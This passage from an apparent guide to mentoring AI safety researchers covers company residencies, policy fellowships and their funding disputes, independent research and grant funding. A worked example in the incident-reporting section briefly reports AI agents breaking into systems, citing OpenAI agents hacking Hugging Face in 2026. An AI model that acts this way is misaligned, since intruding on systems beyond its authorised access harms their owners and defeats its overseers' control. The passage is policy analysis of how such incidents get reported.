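Residents write a lot of code, and Hehir looks for applicants who have shared a codebase with other engineers. Andrin recalled that colleagues' changes often broke things and that it was easy to stay stuck for days or weeks. He advised finding whoever made the change and having them explain it. Code review can teach some of this earlier if the reviewer explains whose work a change might break, as well as correcting the code.

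New researchers also have to learn to use a company's computing resources. In early 2025, no project on Google DeepMind's safety team was held up by a lack of computing, but Rohin Shah, who leads the team, found that experiments took longer and software libraries broke more often than during his doctorate. He attributed this mainly to the size of the experiments. The team tries to use outside infrastructure for small models, at least while checking whether an idea works. A newcomer could likewise start with a model that fits on one chip and make their first mistakes there.

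Staff can also read results that outsiders never see, including information about how the company made its models. Andrin advised newcomers to have coffee with people on other teams, because it is easy to focus on one project and miss related work, and these conversations often lead to new research ideas. Staff can share little of this outside the company. Hehir assumed that Andrin could not discuss the specifics of his own residency project, and Andrin illustrated the work with a published OpenAI paper that he had not worked on.

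After the initial project, OpenAI assigns each resident a major one. The mentor now coaches the resident instead of handing out daily tasks, and the resident presents the work halfway through and at the end. Someone could therefore complete the residency without ever choosing a research question. At Google DeepMind, members of the safety team generally choose their own projects, provided they can find enough collaborators and convince Shah that the work would plausibly help. The part of the team that works on the company's safety framework assigns more of its tasks. Shah guessed that his own views drove half of the team's priorities, though he called the figure "completely made up". A junior researcher who wants to choose a project therefore needs to learn how Shah thinks and when to argue with him.

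### Entry programs in December 2026

| | Length | Mentoring | Participants | Hired afterwards | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Company researchers, ratio not stated | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Mostly outside tools |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | One mentor for each resident | Not stated | No results yet from the latest round | Frontier models |
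| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | One mentor for each resident | About 30 a year (2025) | Nearly all who performed well (2025) | Work inside a research team |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Company researchers, ratio not stated | Not stated | Ends in February 2027 | None |

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic reports hiring over 35 percent of fellows. If that rate covers all 200 or so fellows, the company has hired about 70 of them. In an earlier job description, Anthropic reported that over 40 percent of fellows had received a full-time offer. The lower hiring rate does not necessarily mean that hiring has slowed, since some people turn offers down.

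Selection probably accounts for part of these rates. Larkin cites an estimate that the program accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be roughly 32 people.

The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic pays them the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The latest round of applications closed on 22 November. These residents already have research experience, so a mentor can spend less time teaching them how to run a project and more on what is known about current models. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a separate four-month program, starting in January 2027, for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows get a mentor, a scoped project and access to the company's internal evaluation tools.

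OpenAI residents were earning $210,000 a year in 2025. Lazarus (2025) reported in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* that every resident offered a permanent job had accepted. In its 2026 advertisement, OpenAI says only that it may consider some residents for full-time roles, depending on performance and business needs, so a good resident could leave without an offer. Fellows in OpenAI's Safety Fellowship get credits for using its models but no access to internal systems.

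At Google DeepMind, newcomers can apply for staff posts or work with the safety team from outside. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or research, which rules out most new graduates. In the year to early 2025, about 10 members of the team supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Farquhar and Shah report that many of these researchers now work full-time on safety, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

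### Supervising people who work through AI agents

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading companies, which changes what managers look for in a candidate. Farquhar and Shah care mostly about how productive a candidate will be with strong coding agents. They allow unlimited help from agents in engineering interviews and expect most candidates who decline it to fail. Once hired, a junior spends less time writing code and more time deciding what an agent should build and checking its work.

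Juniors also ask their colleagues fewer questions. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. One engineer, quoted in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Managers used to learn from such questions what a junior had misunderstood. A junior who asks a model instead may get a good answer, but the manager doesn't find out about the misunderstanding.

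Juniors are also losing the routine tasks they used to learn from. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that small fixes and simple features, the usual work of new graduates, are the easiest for AI to take over. If juniors learn less as a result, nobody will notice until they would have moved into senior work, in 2030 or later.

Experiments lend this worry some support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Easier access led people to ask for help more often, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Some of them may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with, and logic puzzles are very different from safety research.

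But *When the Scaffold Stays On*, which followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, suggests that the harm depends on how people use AI. A style of practice typical of AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made the rosters for two major international contests, one of them for university students. Among newer users who reached the university contest, those who had shifted furthest toward that style did better than the others when working without AI. This is probably because contests that ban AI select people who learned from it and screen out those who only delegated to it. Two junior researchers can submit equally good code written with agents and still differ greatly in skill, so an interviewer who allows agents may not be able to tell them apart without asking why the code works.

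So far, companies have mostly changed how they hire. Google DeepMind tests candidates on working with agents, while Anthropic is recruiting senior people from other fields, partly because it thinks framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing are becoming more important. Neither measure teaches junior researchers to judge an agent's work. The employers MATS interviewed suggested letting fellows practice on a large shared codebase and submit changes for others to review, which is closer to teaching.

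Managers could also set exercises, such as giving a junior researcher ten changes written by an agent to review, four of them with a planted mistake. One mistake might be an evaluation that drops every transcript in which the model refused to answer. If the junior researcher approves three of the four flawed changes, they are not ready to merge an agent's work alone. Before each important experiment, they could also work out by hand what the code should do on five cases and write down the answers, which takes about an hour and gives them something to check the agent's work against.

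### When company supervision fails

OpenAI promises residents work on a team's top priorities rather than side projects. Without such a promise, a team under deadline pressure can easily use a junior as spare labor, moving them between other people's projects to clean data or rerun evaluations. This work may be useful to the company, and the junior may get good reviews for it. A midterm presentation helps expose the problem, because a junior who has spent three months on other people's tasks will have no question of their own to present. The manager should then give them one piece of work to own from hypothesis to write-up.

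A reorganization can remove a new researcher's manager. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) lists three safety-related teams that OpenAI dissolved in under two years. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in mid-2023, pledging it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team that October when its leader left, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. Someone who joined any of these teams expecting several years under the same manager would have been disappointed.

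Juniors can limit the damage of losing a manager by getting a second senior researcher, preferably on another team, to read their work every month or so. If the manager leaves, that person can give a reference or argue for finishing a project. A departing manager should write down what the junior has done and what was promised about promotion, since a new manager will know neither.

Confidentiality can make a manager's mistakes harder to catch. The people best placed to notice an error about an experiment may work elsewhere, and the junior researcher cannot show it to them. The best substitute is a reviewer inside the company who has no stake in the project. The junior researcher can also ask permission to reproduce a puzzling result on an open model, which outsiders can then discuss. Company fellows are less affected because they work mostly with public tools and aim to publish, but this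 also means they learn less about how the company's own models are built and tested.

### Whose priorities juniors learn

Neel Nanda makes a strong case for companies as places to learn technical skills. Some safety questions, such as whether a method still works in a real product, are also very hard to study anywhere else.

Juniors also risk absorbing the company's view of which questions matter. Shah used to think his team should work on whatever seemed most important. By early 2025 he preferred research that Google DeepMind would probably adopt or that needed a large company's resources, and he was more likely to recommend outside collaborations for anything else. This division of work is sensible, but a junior trained only at a company gets most of their practice on the company's share. Farquhar and Shah also admit that their team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to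 some useful work on present ones, and new staff could easily pick up the same bias.

Anthropic's fellowship has widened. USC Viterbi lists tracks for January 2027 in machine learning performance and reinforcement learning, alongside those in safety, security, and economics and policy. Fellows on the first two tracks may learn a great deal, but much of it is at least as useful for making models more capable as for making them safe.

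Companies may also draw mentors away from other programs. Ethan Perez, who has supervised MATS fellows, is a potential mentor for both the Anthropic Fellows Program and the Anthropic Residency, and any time he spends on one program is unavailable to the others. But some of that time might otherwise have gone to research rather than mentoring. Company staff can mentor many people outside the company when managers encourage it, as Google DeepMind's staff did with 50 outside researchers.

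A fellowship is a fairly safe way for a new researcher to try a company, since it ends after a few months and usually produces a publication. Before accepting a permanent job, they should ask their future manager which safety project the team most recently turned down, and why. If every reason concerns the next product launch, the researcher will learn to build safety methods into products but will get little practice in judging which risks are worth working on.

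## Supervising governance and policy researchers

Governance researchers study what governments and companies should do about AI, and policy work turns their answers into laws, regulations and official practice. Mentors in both areas have less evidence for assessing a fellow's judgment than technical mentors do. A technical fellow can often test an idea overnight, but a fellow who proposes a reporting rule may wait years for anyone to adopt it, and by then other people will have proposed something similar. Until then, nearly all the feedback comes from the mentor and from officials who can say whether the idea is usable.

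Those officials have little time to read. One 2025 fellow of TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, became a House legislative assistant whose job covers labor, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technology (TechCongress, 2026).

Good advice can also arrive too late. As TechCongress explains, some bills reach the House floor under a closed rule, which allows no amendments, so even a well-drafted amendment is useless by then. Elections also change who reads the advice. According to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. Fellows who start that month should check who now runs the committee they hope to advise.

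### What employers found missing

In the MATS interviews of late 2025, employers said the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how regulation works. They could learn much of this from a book, but employers thought that political timing, working with both parties and getting something through a bureaucracy were largely tacit skills, learned through mentoring and government internships. Employers also wanted people who could explain technical matters to non-experts, accept partial wins and get on with opponents.

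In interviews with MATS, employers considered placing fellows inside real policy processes far more valuable than having them complete independent policy projects. MATS held fewer interviews on governance, so this may be the opinion of only a few people. They were also judging who would be easy to employ, not which kind of program leads to better policy.

GovAI's part-time US AI Policy Program, whose fourth cohort finishes in December 2026, takes people who already work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks (GovAI, 2026). They presumably need more help with AI than with procedure.

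### Fellowships, placements and policy streams

| | Who supervises | What the fellow produces | What the fellow mainly learns | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | A supervisor from its team or network | Report, article or op-ed | Choosing and answering a policy question | 12 weeks |
| IAPS | A mentor from its team or network | Policy project | Practical policy analysis | 12 weeks |
| Pivotal | The mentor the fellow applied to | Paper or memo | Narrowing and defending an argument | 9 weeks |
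| Horizon | Staff of the host office | The host's own work | How an institution makes decisions | 6 or 12 months, renewable |
| TechCongress | Congressional staff | Memos, letters, hearing preparation | How Congress works | About a year |
| Federation of American Scientists | Its staff guide part-time fellows | Progress toward adopting the fellow's idea | Persuading officials and building coalitions | 5 months |
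| Policy streams at MATS | The stream's mentor | Usually a paper | Policy research among technical researchers | 12 weeks |

Research fellowships give fellows the most freedom. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, fellows explore the field for two weeks before settling on a proposal with their supervisor's input. The next Washington round pays $21,000, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. These fellows learn about procedure mostly secondhand, from supervisors and visiting speakers.

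Some fellowships offer projects that someone already wants done. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects pitched by GovAI or its partners, which in summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute. It is less clear whether fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) choose their own projects. Its *AI Policy Fellowship* notice describes an independent project with a mentor, while another notice for the same 2026 round describes working on an expert's own portfolio. Applicants should ask which kind of project they would have. A fellow who adds to an expert's portfolio is more likely to produce work that someone is waiting to read, but gets less practice in choosing a question.

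Researchers can learn procedure directly through placements. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays fellows to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train part-time from January to March 2027, then spend two months finding a host, which supervises and directs all their work. Base salaries range from $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, to over $190,000 for senior fellows. TechCongress gave its 16 fellows for 2026 three weeks of orientation, including how to write a memo and plan a hearing, before they interviewed with offices.

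Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, stay outside government. They receive $5,000 to work part-time on moving one idea toward adoption, according to the federation's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*. The federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that the current cohort was chosen from 3,700 applicants.

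Policy fellows in technical programs can ask the people who test AI systems what those systems do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship*, which ran in San Francisco in summer 2026 and paid $25,000, offered events with technical researchers and time for scholars to turn their research toward AI. But San Francisco is far from the officials policy fellows may want to reach. MATS has also struggled to recruit governance mentors.

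Most placement fellows seem to stay in policy. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's charity evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that 100 percent of fellows stayed in policy and public service after finishing. TechCongress has placed over 130 fellows, 35 of whom became full-time congressional staff, but the 35 excludes fellows who took jobs in agencies and think tanks. None of these figures isolates the effect of the placement, because people who apply probably already want a career in government.

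### Narrowing a question on incident reporting

One Pivotal fellow with a legal background wanted to study AI companies' liability in the UK. Three or four suitable mentors were unavailable, and the fellow found one only shortly before the program began. The two met weekly and spent the first three weeks narrowing the question. The fellow also sent short documents to outside experts in AI governance and law, telling them what feedback would help and that reading would take 15 to 20 minutes. The fellow and mentor then discussed the experts' comments and decided what to change. Discussions with other fellows showed where non-lawyers had trouble following the argument. The fellow came to see the weekly meetings as central to the program. The fellow also advises others to consider writing a memo for members of parliament instead of an academic paper.

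In a hypothetical 12-week project that follows similar steps, a fellow in Washington asks how governments should make AI companies report serious incidents. The outline covers five kinds of incident in four countries, or 20 cases. At two days each, they would take 40 of the 50 working days left after two weeks of orientation.

In week three, the mentor asks whose decision the answer could change, and the fellow cannot name anyone. They narrow the question to break-ins by AI agents in the United States. Officials are already interested in these because OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

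The fellow plans to write for Congress. But the mentor, who used to work at a federal agency, knows that another agency is revising the form companies use to report cyberattacks, and that this agency can add questions without a new law. So in week four the project becomes a memo to that agency on what the form should ask when an AI agent carried out the attack, and the fellow drafts 14 questions.

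In week six, the mentor suggests six practitioners as reviewers and introduces the fellow to two of them. Four of the six reply. A former official warns that the White House budget office has to approve the form, and that a long list of additions will delay it. An incident responder at a power company says that nobody knows in the first three days why an agent acted as it did. The fellow keeps three questions (whether an AI agent was involved, which model it used, and whether it still has access) and moves questions about causes to a follow-up report. Without the reviewers, the mentor could have improved the reasoning behind all 14 questions and not noticed that companies couldn't answer most of them in time.

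The fellow expects to finish in week 12, but the agency stops accepting comments at the end of week 9. The mentor advises sending two pages in week 8, before the last-minute comments arrive, and writing the longer paper afterwards. An analyst at the agency writes back to ask how a company would identify the model.

Even if the final form includes the first question, the fellow won't know whether the memo was the reason. The analyst's reply is better evidence that somebody read the memo. The mentor can judge what the fellow has learned by whether the next proposal starts with a named office and a date.

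### Unread reports and the wrong kind of expertise

Fellows often write reports that no official reads, partly because a finished paper is the obvious thing to show at the end of a program. A mentor can usually predict this. If a fellow is a third of the way through and nobody has agreed to read a draft, it is time to change the audience or the question.

A paper without an immediate reader can still be useful if officials later become interested in its subject. GovAI, for example, counts its early work on compute governance (regulating AI through the computing power it needs) among its contributions to American policy. The mentor and fellow should agree early on whether they are writing for later use or for a decision next month. A memo has to arrive in time for the decision, so it may not be able to treat the evidence as fully as a paper meant for later.

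Some mentors are good researchers but have never worked in policy. Their comments make the argument more rigorous and the document longer, but they rarely ask who has the authority to act on it. A former official who reads two drafts can make up for much of this. Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time online program that runs from September to May, matches participants with experienced policy practitioners (Horizon, 2026).

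Placements can have the opposite problem. A senior aide knows how to move a bill but may not notice when the fellow's technical claim is wrong, since offices take these fellows because their own staff lack technical expertise. The fellow usually can't show an unpublished bill to an outside researcher, but asking a general question, such as how reliably anyone can measure a model's hacking ability, reveals much less.

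### Who pays for fellows in Congress

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon was paying AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

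Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Open Philanthropy's funding of the fellows a conflict of interest, citing its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a separate foundation.

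Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursues no particular policy goals, does not select for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied having a financial motive or any active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect any particular worldview.

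In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism. The article noted that some fellows had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support for advanced chips bound for China. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American customers priority for such chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Horizon replied that host organizations entirely drive fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

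Host offices supervise the fellows, which is a good answer to the charge that a funder gives them orders. But a funder could still have influence through who gets selected and what the training covers. The Banks case is little evidence either way, because a senator already worried about China would be likely both to want such a fellow and to write such a bill. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices that want a fellow don't get one. Horizon could help compare what those offices later did on AI with what the host offices did, which would be better evidence than anecdotes about single bills.

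Disclosure of Horizon's funding is still incomplete. Drawing on tax filings, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 39 percent came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. In 2024, another $10.9 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money for donors not named in the filings. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. Stretton's complaint about the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress applies more directly to a group of fellows that the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

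Funding can also become a political problem for the host office, which may have to defend a fellow's funding even if nobody objects to the fellow's work. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that senior defense officials publicly attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026.

Stretton's rule would keep most fellows with AI safety funding from working on AI safety, which is what many offices want them for. Zwetsloot argues that offices need in-house expertise partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. A narrower rule would require offices to disclose who pays their fellows and to keep fellows off bills that directly affect a company that funds them or recently employed them. In 2023, this rule would have applied to a fellow who came straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office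 when Blumenthal was proposing licenses for companies developing advanced AI.

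## Getting guidance without a formal supervisor

Many alignment researchers have nobody who expects to see their work. They may be between programs, living on a grant, doing safety research alongside an unrelated doctorate, or based far from hubs such as Berkeley and London.

Few figures show how common it is to work without a formal supervisor. In winter 2023–24, 24 percent of MATS fellows would otherwise have worked without a mentor, but MATS had selected all of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people work alone today. Rocket and colleagues also found that by the end of the program, fellows saw mentorship and collaborators as less of an obstacle than before, but funding as more of one.

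Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* while he was a doctoral student. Independent research seems paradoxical to him because people who can set a good agenda and correct their own mistakes can often get hired, while people who can't will probably do poor research alone. But he sees many exceptions, such as side projects during a degree, agendas that no organization is pursuing, and periods when there are too few jobs for good applicants. He advises people to start by deciding whether they want to produce new results or build skills, because many who ask him about independent research turn out to need the skills first.

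### Replacing what a supervisor supplies

| What a supervisor supplies | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A senior researcher's comments on a short plan | Nobody revisits the plan when results come in |
| Criticism | A peer group, forum comments, language models | Peers may have the same blind spots, and many posts get no comments |
| Accountability | A collaborator, a publication date, reports to a funder | Only the collaborator will notice a bad week |
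| References | Co-authors, published work | Both take months to acquire |
| Computing | Money in the grant budget, small open models | No access to the most advanced models' internals |
| Emotional support | People in a shared office, a coach | A coach may not be able to tell whether the project is really going badly |

Hobbhahn recommends writing two or three pages about a project before starting it, covering its goal, how it would help, the concrete steps and how it relates to other work. A more senior person can then say whether the project is worthwhile and whether someone could do it independently. People who ask for feedback too early get comments they could have thought of themselves, but if they wait too long they may already have wasted weeks.

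Shared offices make it easier to get quick comments. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) lets individuals apply for a visiting membership, which includes communal spaces, an online chat community and bookable desks. LISA describes this membership as suitable for people who usually work elsewhere and come in occasionally (*Membership overview*). The office is still in use, since LASR's next participants will work there (*LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*).

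FAR AI runs FAR.Labs in Berkeley, where independent researchers are welcome and have access to desks, seminars and daily meals. According to FAR AI's *Programs* page, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover costs. Someone who lives far from any hub could use a visit to find one or two people who will keep meeting by video afterwards.

Some grantmakers also give advice. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who usually has at least a short call with the people they fund, and who tries to be a helpful mentor rather than an overbearing assessor. A grantmaker may have seen many similar projects fail and be able to explain why, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to hide bad news from them.

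Free calls with advisers are easy to find, but few of them are about research. On 16 March 2026, AISafety.com's *Advisors* list had 19 active entries, 15 of them focused on careers or ways to contribute. These 15 include 80,000 Hours, the volunteer group AI Safety Quest, and Safe AI Germany, which advises mid-career and senior professionals. Only one entry, an individual who goes by Gurkenglas, offers general advice on alignment research. Sync Coaching has a trained counselor who helps people with emotional and interpersonal skills. The list marks three services as inactive, including Arkose, which advised experienced machine learning researchers, and Nonlinear, which advised people thinking of starting an organization.

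### How to ask a busy researcher for advice

Busy people turn down many requests because the purpose is unclear. In *Tips for asking people for things*, an engineering manager at Wave describes getting enough requests at one conference to fill nearly all of their free time. The manager declined most of them because they gave too little detail to judge whether a conversation would be useful.

*Asking for advice*, by a member of 80,000 Hours' staff, recommends approaching the one or two people best placed to help rather than sending the same message to ten. The message should explain why the researcher chose that person and include a short document written for an outsider, since internal notes are usually too long and assume too much context.

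A question to an adviser should be specific enough to answer quickly. An adviser asked "How do I get better at research?" has to do most of the thinking, but one asked to choose between two experiments can answer right away. Questions about the adviser's own experience, such as what surprised them in a similar project, are also easy to answer.

A request for guidance might read: "I'm testing whether a model's stated reasons for refusing a request are the real ones. You ran into a similar problem in your last paper. I have money for one of two experiments and lean towards the first. Could you read one page, which should take ten minutes, and tell me which experiment you would drop? I have to decide by 15 January. A call would be fine too."

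Offering advisers a choice between a call and written comments matters because their preferences differ. In *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice*, an adviser who often talks to people hoping to work on AI safety describes two one-hour calls without preparation as much less effort than one call that needs an hour of reading beforehand. This adviser likes to open the document during the call and comment on it live. Others would rather write comments and skip the call.

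During a call, the researcher should keep the conversation moving and, as with a mentor, guess the adviser's answers before hearing them and restate them afterwards. They should speak up if the adviser has misunderstood the situation or is explaining something the researcher already knows. Defending the plan against every criticism uses up time that the adviser could spend offering more criticism.

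Afterwards, the researcher should think for a day or two before changing anything, since the adviser has spent only minutes on a problem the researcher has worked on for weeks. A few months later, they should write again to say what they did differently and how it turned out, even if they decided against the advice. Both advisers value these follow-ups because they learn from them whether such calls are worth their time. Following up also makes a second request easier, and after three or four exchanges the adviser may know the work well enough to give a reference.

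### Why volunteer matching schemes lapse

Several groups have tried to find advisers for people who lack one. In June 2022, Hobbhahn and others started AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, whose pilot had five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees. Pairs typically met for 30 to 60 minutes every one to four weeks. Three of the five mentors thought it was worth their time, and the other two thought it would be with some changes. The program is no longer active, perhaps partly because Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research.

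A later program, Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS), ran one pilot season. According to *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia*, pairs met about six times over three months, and mentees found it useful. The organizers wanted to repeat it, but many took new jobs or other demanding projects, so they decided to send AI safety mentors to Sci.STEPS, a similar program for young scientists generally. Sci.STEPS asks mentors for at least two hours a month for three months. This six-hour minimum is a quarter of the mentoring a typical MATS fellow gets. Sci.STEPS pays neither its mentors nor its organizers, and usually has more mentees than mentors.

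MAGIS ended because it relied on volunteers, not because people disliked it. Volunteers have the most time for such schemes when they are between jobs or early in their careers, and the most capable are likely to be hired soonest. Mentors leave for similar reasons, and nobody is paid to replace them.

Paying a coordinator would fix part of this cheaply. If each of 50 pairs needs half an hour of administration a month, the work would take 25 hours a month and cost $12,000 a year at $40 an hour, less than one MATS fellow's summer stipend. A coordinator could keep the scheme running and the pairs in contact, but would still have to find mentors willing to work unpaid.

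### What independent work is like

The most enthusiastic account is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He set his own agenda, spent about a day on each grant application, and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. He had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before getting his first grant a year later.

*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes two months on a grant, spent working on a series of open problems for a week or two each. The researcher loved the freedom but found it hard to know when to change direction, whether a day's work was enough, and whether it was all right to take a holiday. Running experiments took less time than expected, but deciding what to do next and writing up results, which a supervisor would usually help with, took much longer. Moving from home to a shared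 office for the second month "made a lot of difference". An application for further funding then failed, and the researcher signed up to deliver food.

Others fared worse. *I'm leaving AI alignment* recounts a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The researcher had funding for only nine months of it, all between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected the researcher's applications, and no other promising source of funding was left. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is mostly about "flailing around unsure of what to do", though its author eventually found suitable work in the field.

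Such accounts can't show how often independent work succeeds, because people choose whether to publish them. Hobbhahn, whose own experience was great, thinks results vary widely and the typical project achieves much less than it could have. In the typical case he describes, a researcher wins a grant with a plausible proposal, runs into obstacles and narrows the project, then narrows it again to a small part of the original question. The grant runs out, and the researcher publishes something unfinished, gets a few kind comments and moves on.

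Narrowing a question once is normal. If a researcher narrows it again without having discussed it with anyone, the topic is probably drifting, and it is time to show someone the original plan next to the current one. Hobbhahn drops a project if further work is not very likely to change his final decision about it.

Isolation can start well before a researcher feels lonely. One person who answered a forum question about obstacles (*As an independent researcher, what are the biggest...*) ranked working alone above the lack of long-term funding. An early sign is going two weeks without showing anyone a result, perhaps because the researcher keeps waiting until it looks better. An easy remedy is a fixed weekly call with another independent researcher in which both show unfinished work.

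Independent researchers often publish work that hardly anyone reads. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts that look unpromising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work. Silence could therefore mean that the idea is bad or that nobody saw it. He suggests messaging people directly to ask what they think, because they are much more likely to give their opinion when asked. A researcher who can't name two or three people who would use the result has reason to worry before writing the post.

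Income gaps are the easiest problem to predict. Suppose a funder holds a round every three months and takes another month to decide. Someone who just misses a deadline waits four months for an answer. To be safe, a person on a six-month grant must therefore have the next application ready after two months, when they have little to show. Anyone halfway through a grant with no application under way should start one that week and also look for part-time work.

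### Where the money comes from now

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the usual funder for people outside institutions. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains that its managers have other work they consider more valuable and that many other grantmakers have entered the field. Unusual grants, such as those to individuals, also created legal difficulties for its host organization. Some guides are outdated, including a 2026 version of AISafety.com's *Funding* list, which still shows the fund as open.

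The Transformative AI Fund is taking over much of the role of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects its grants to typically be under $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Unless it raises more money, its starting budget of about $1 million will fund only about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size.

Other funders have more money. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together, is expected to give out about $20 million in its first round and to hold further rounds every three months. Individuals can apply, though they compete with organizations. About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money will go to its existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through this platform. Manifund's grantmaking.ai also held a round for individuals and organizations in July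 2026.

### Should funders require a mentor?

Funders differ in how much evidence they require before backing someone who works alone. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and hopes that a few big successes will make up for them. Manifund's round was open to exploratory work only if the applicant's earlier accomplishments justified it, and grantees had to post public updates every quarter. FAR AI currently considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more.

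Wentworth makes the best case for unsupervised work. He thinks alignment researchers don't yet have the right framing of the problem, so the field needs people not committed to senior researchers' existing strategies. Requiring a mentor would select against those people, as well as anyone who lives far from the hubs and has no contacts. But Wentworth was writing mainly for people with roughly graduate-level technical skills. His argument is much weaker for beginners, who are more likely to repeat an old idea without knowing it.

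Hobbhahn worries that independent research will become the standard answer whenever organizations can't hire enough people. He fears that this would waste talent and that people who have a bad experience may give up on AI safety. These risks are a good reason for funders to be careful, but requiring beginners to have mentors would use up mentors' time, which is already scarce. If a funder backed 100 beginners for six months and each needed an hour a week with a mentor, the meetings would take 2,600 hours, or 1.3 years of a senior researcher's working time.

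Giving each of 100 projects a one-hour review after two months would take only 100 hours. If one review in ten rescued a project that would otherwise have wasted its last four months, the reviews would save 40 months of work. Lightcone Commons already pays evaluators 2 percent of the grants they recommend, which is $800 on a $40,000 grant, and a funder could set aside a similar sum for the review. Beginners would need to know from the start that they won't lose the rest of the grant if they admit that an experiment failed.

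## Using language models for research feedback

Someone without a supervisor can get comments on a plan from a language model at any hour, and a fellow can get them between meetings with a mentor. Models are good at finding mistakes in finished work but much less reliable at judging which work is worth starting.

Research feedback covers at least six tasks, and a model needs different material for each.

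| Task | What to give the model | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining background | The paper itself, and what the reader already knows | Find the passage behind each claim, then explain the idea to a colleague without notes |
| Criticizing a plan | The question, the planned comparison and earlier results | Run the cheapest experiment that would show whether the objection is right |
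| Reviewing a draft | The whole paper, with appendices and the reviewing criteria | Find each alleged fault in the text before changing anything |
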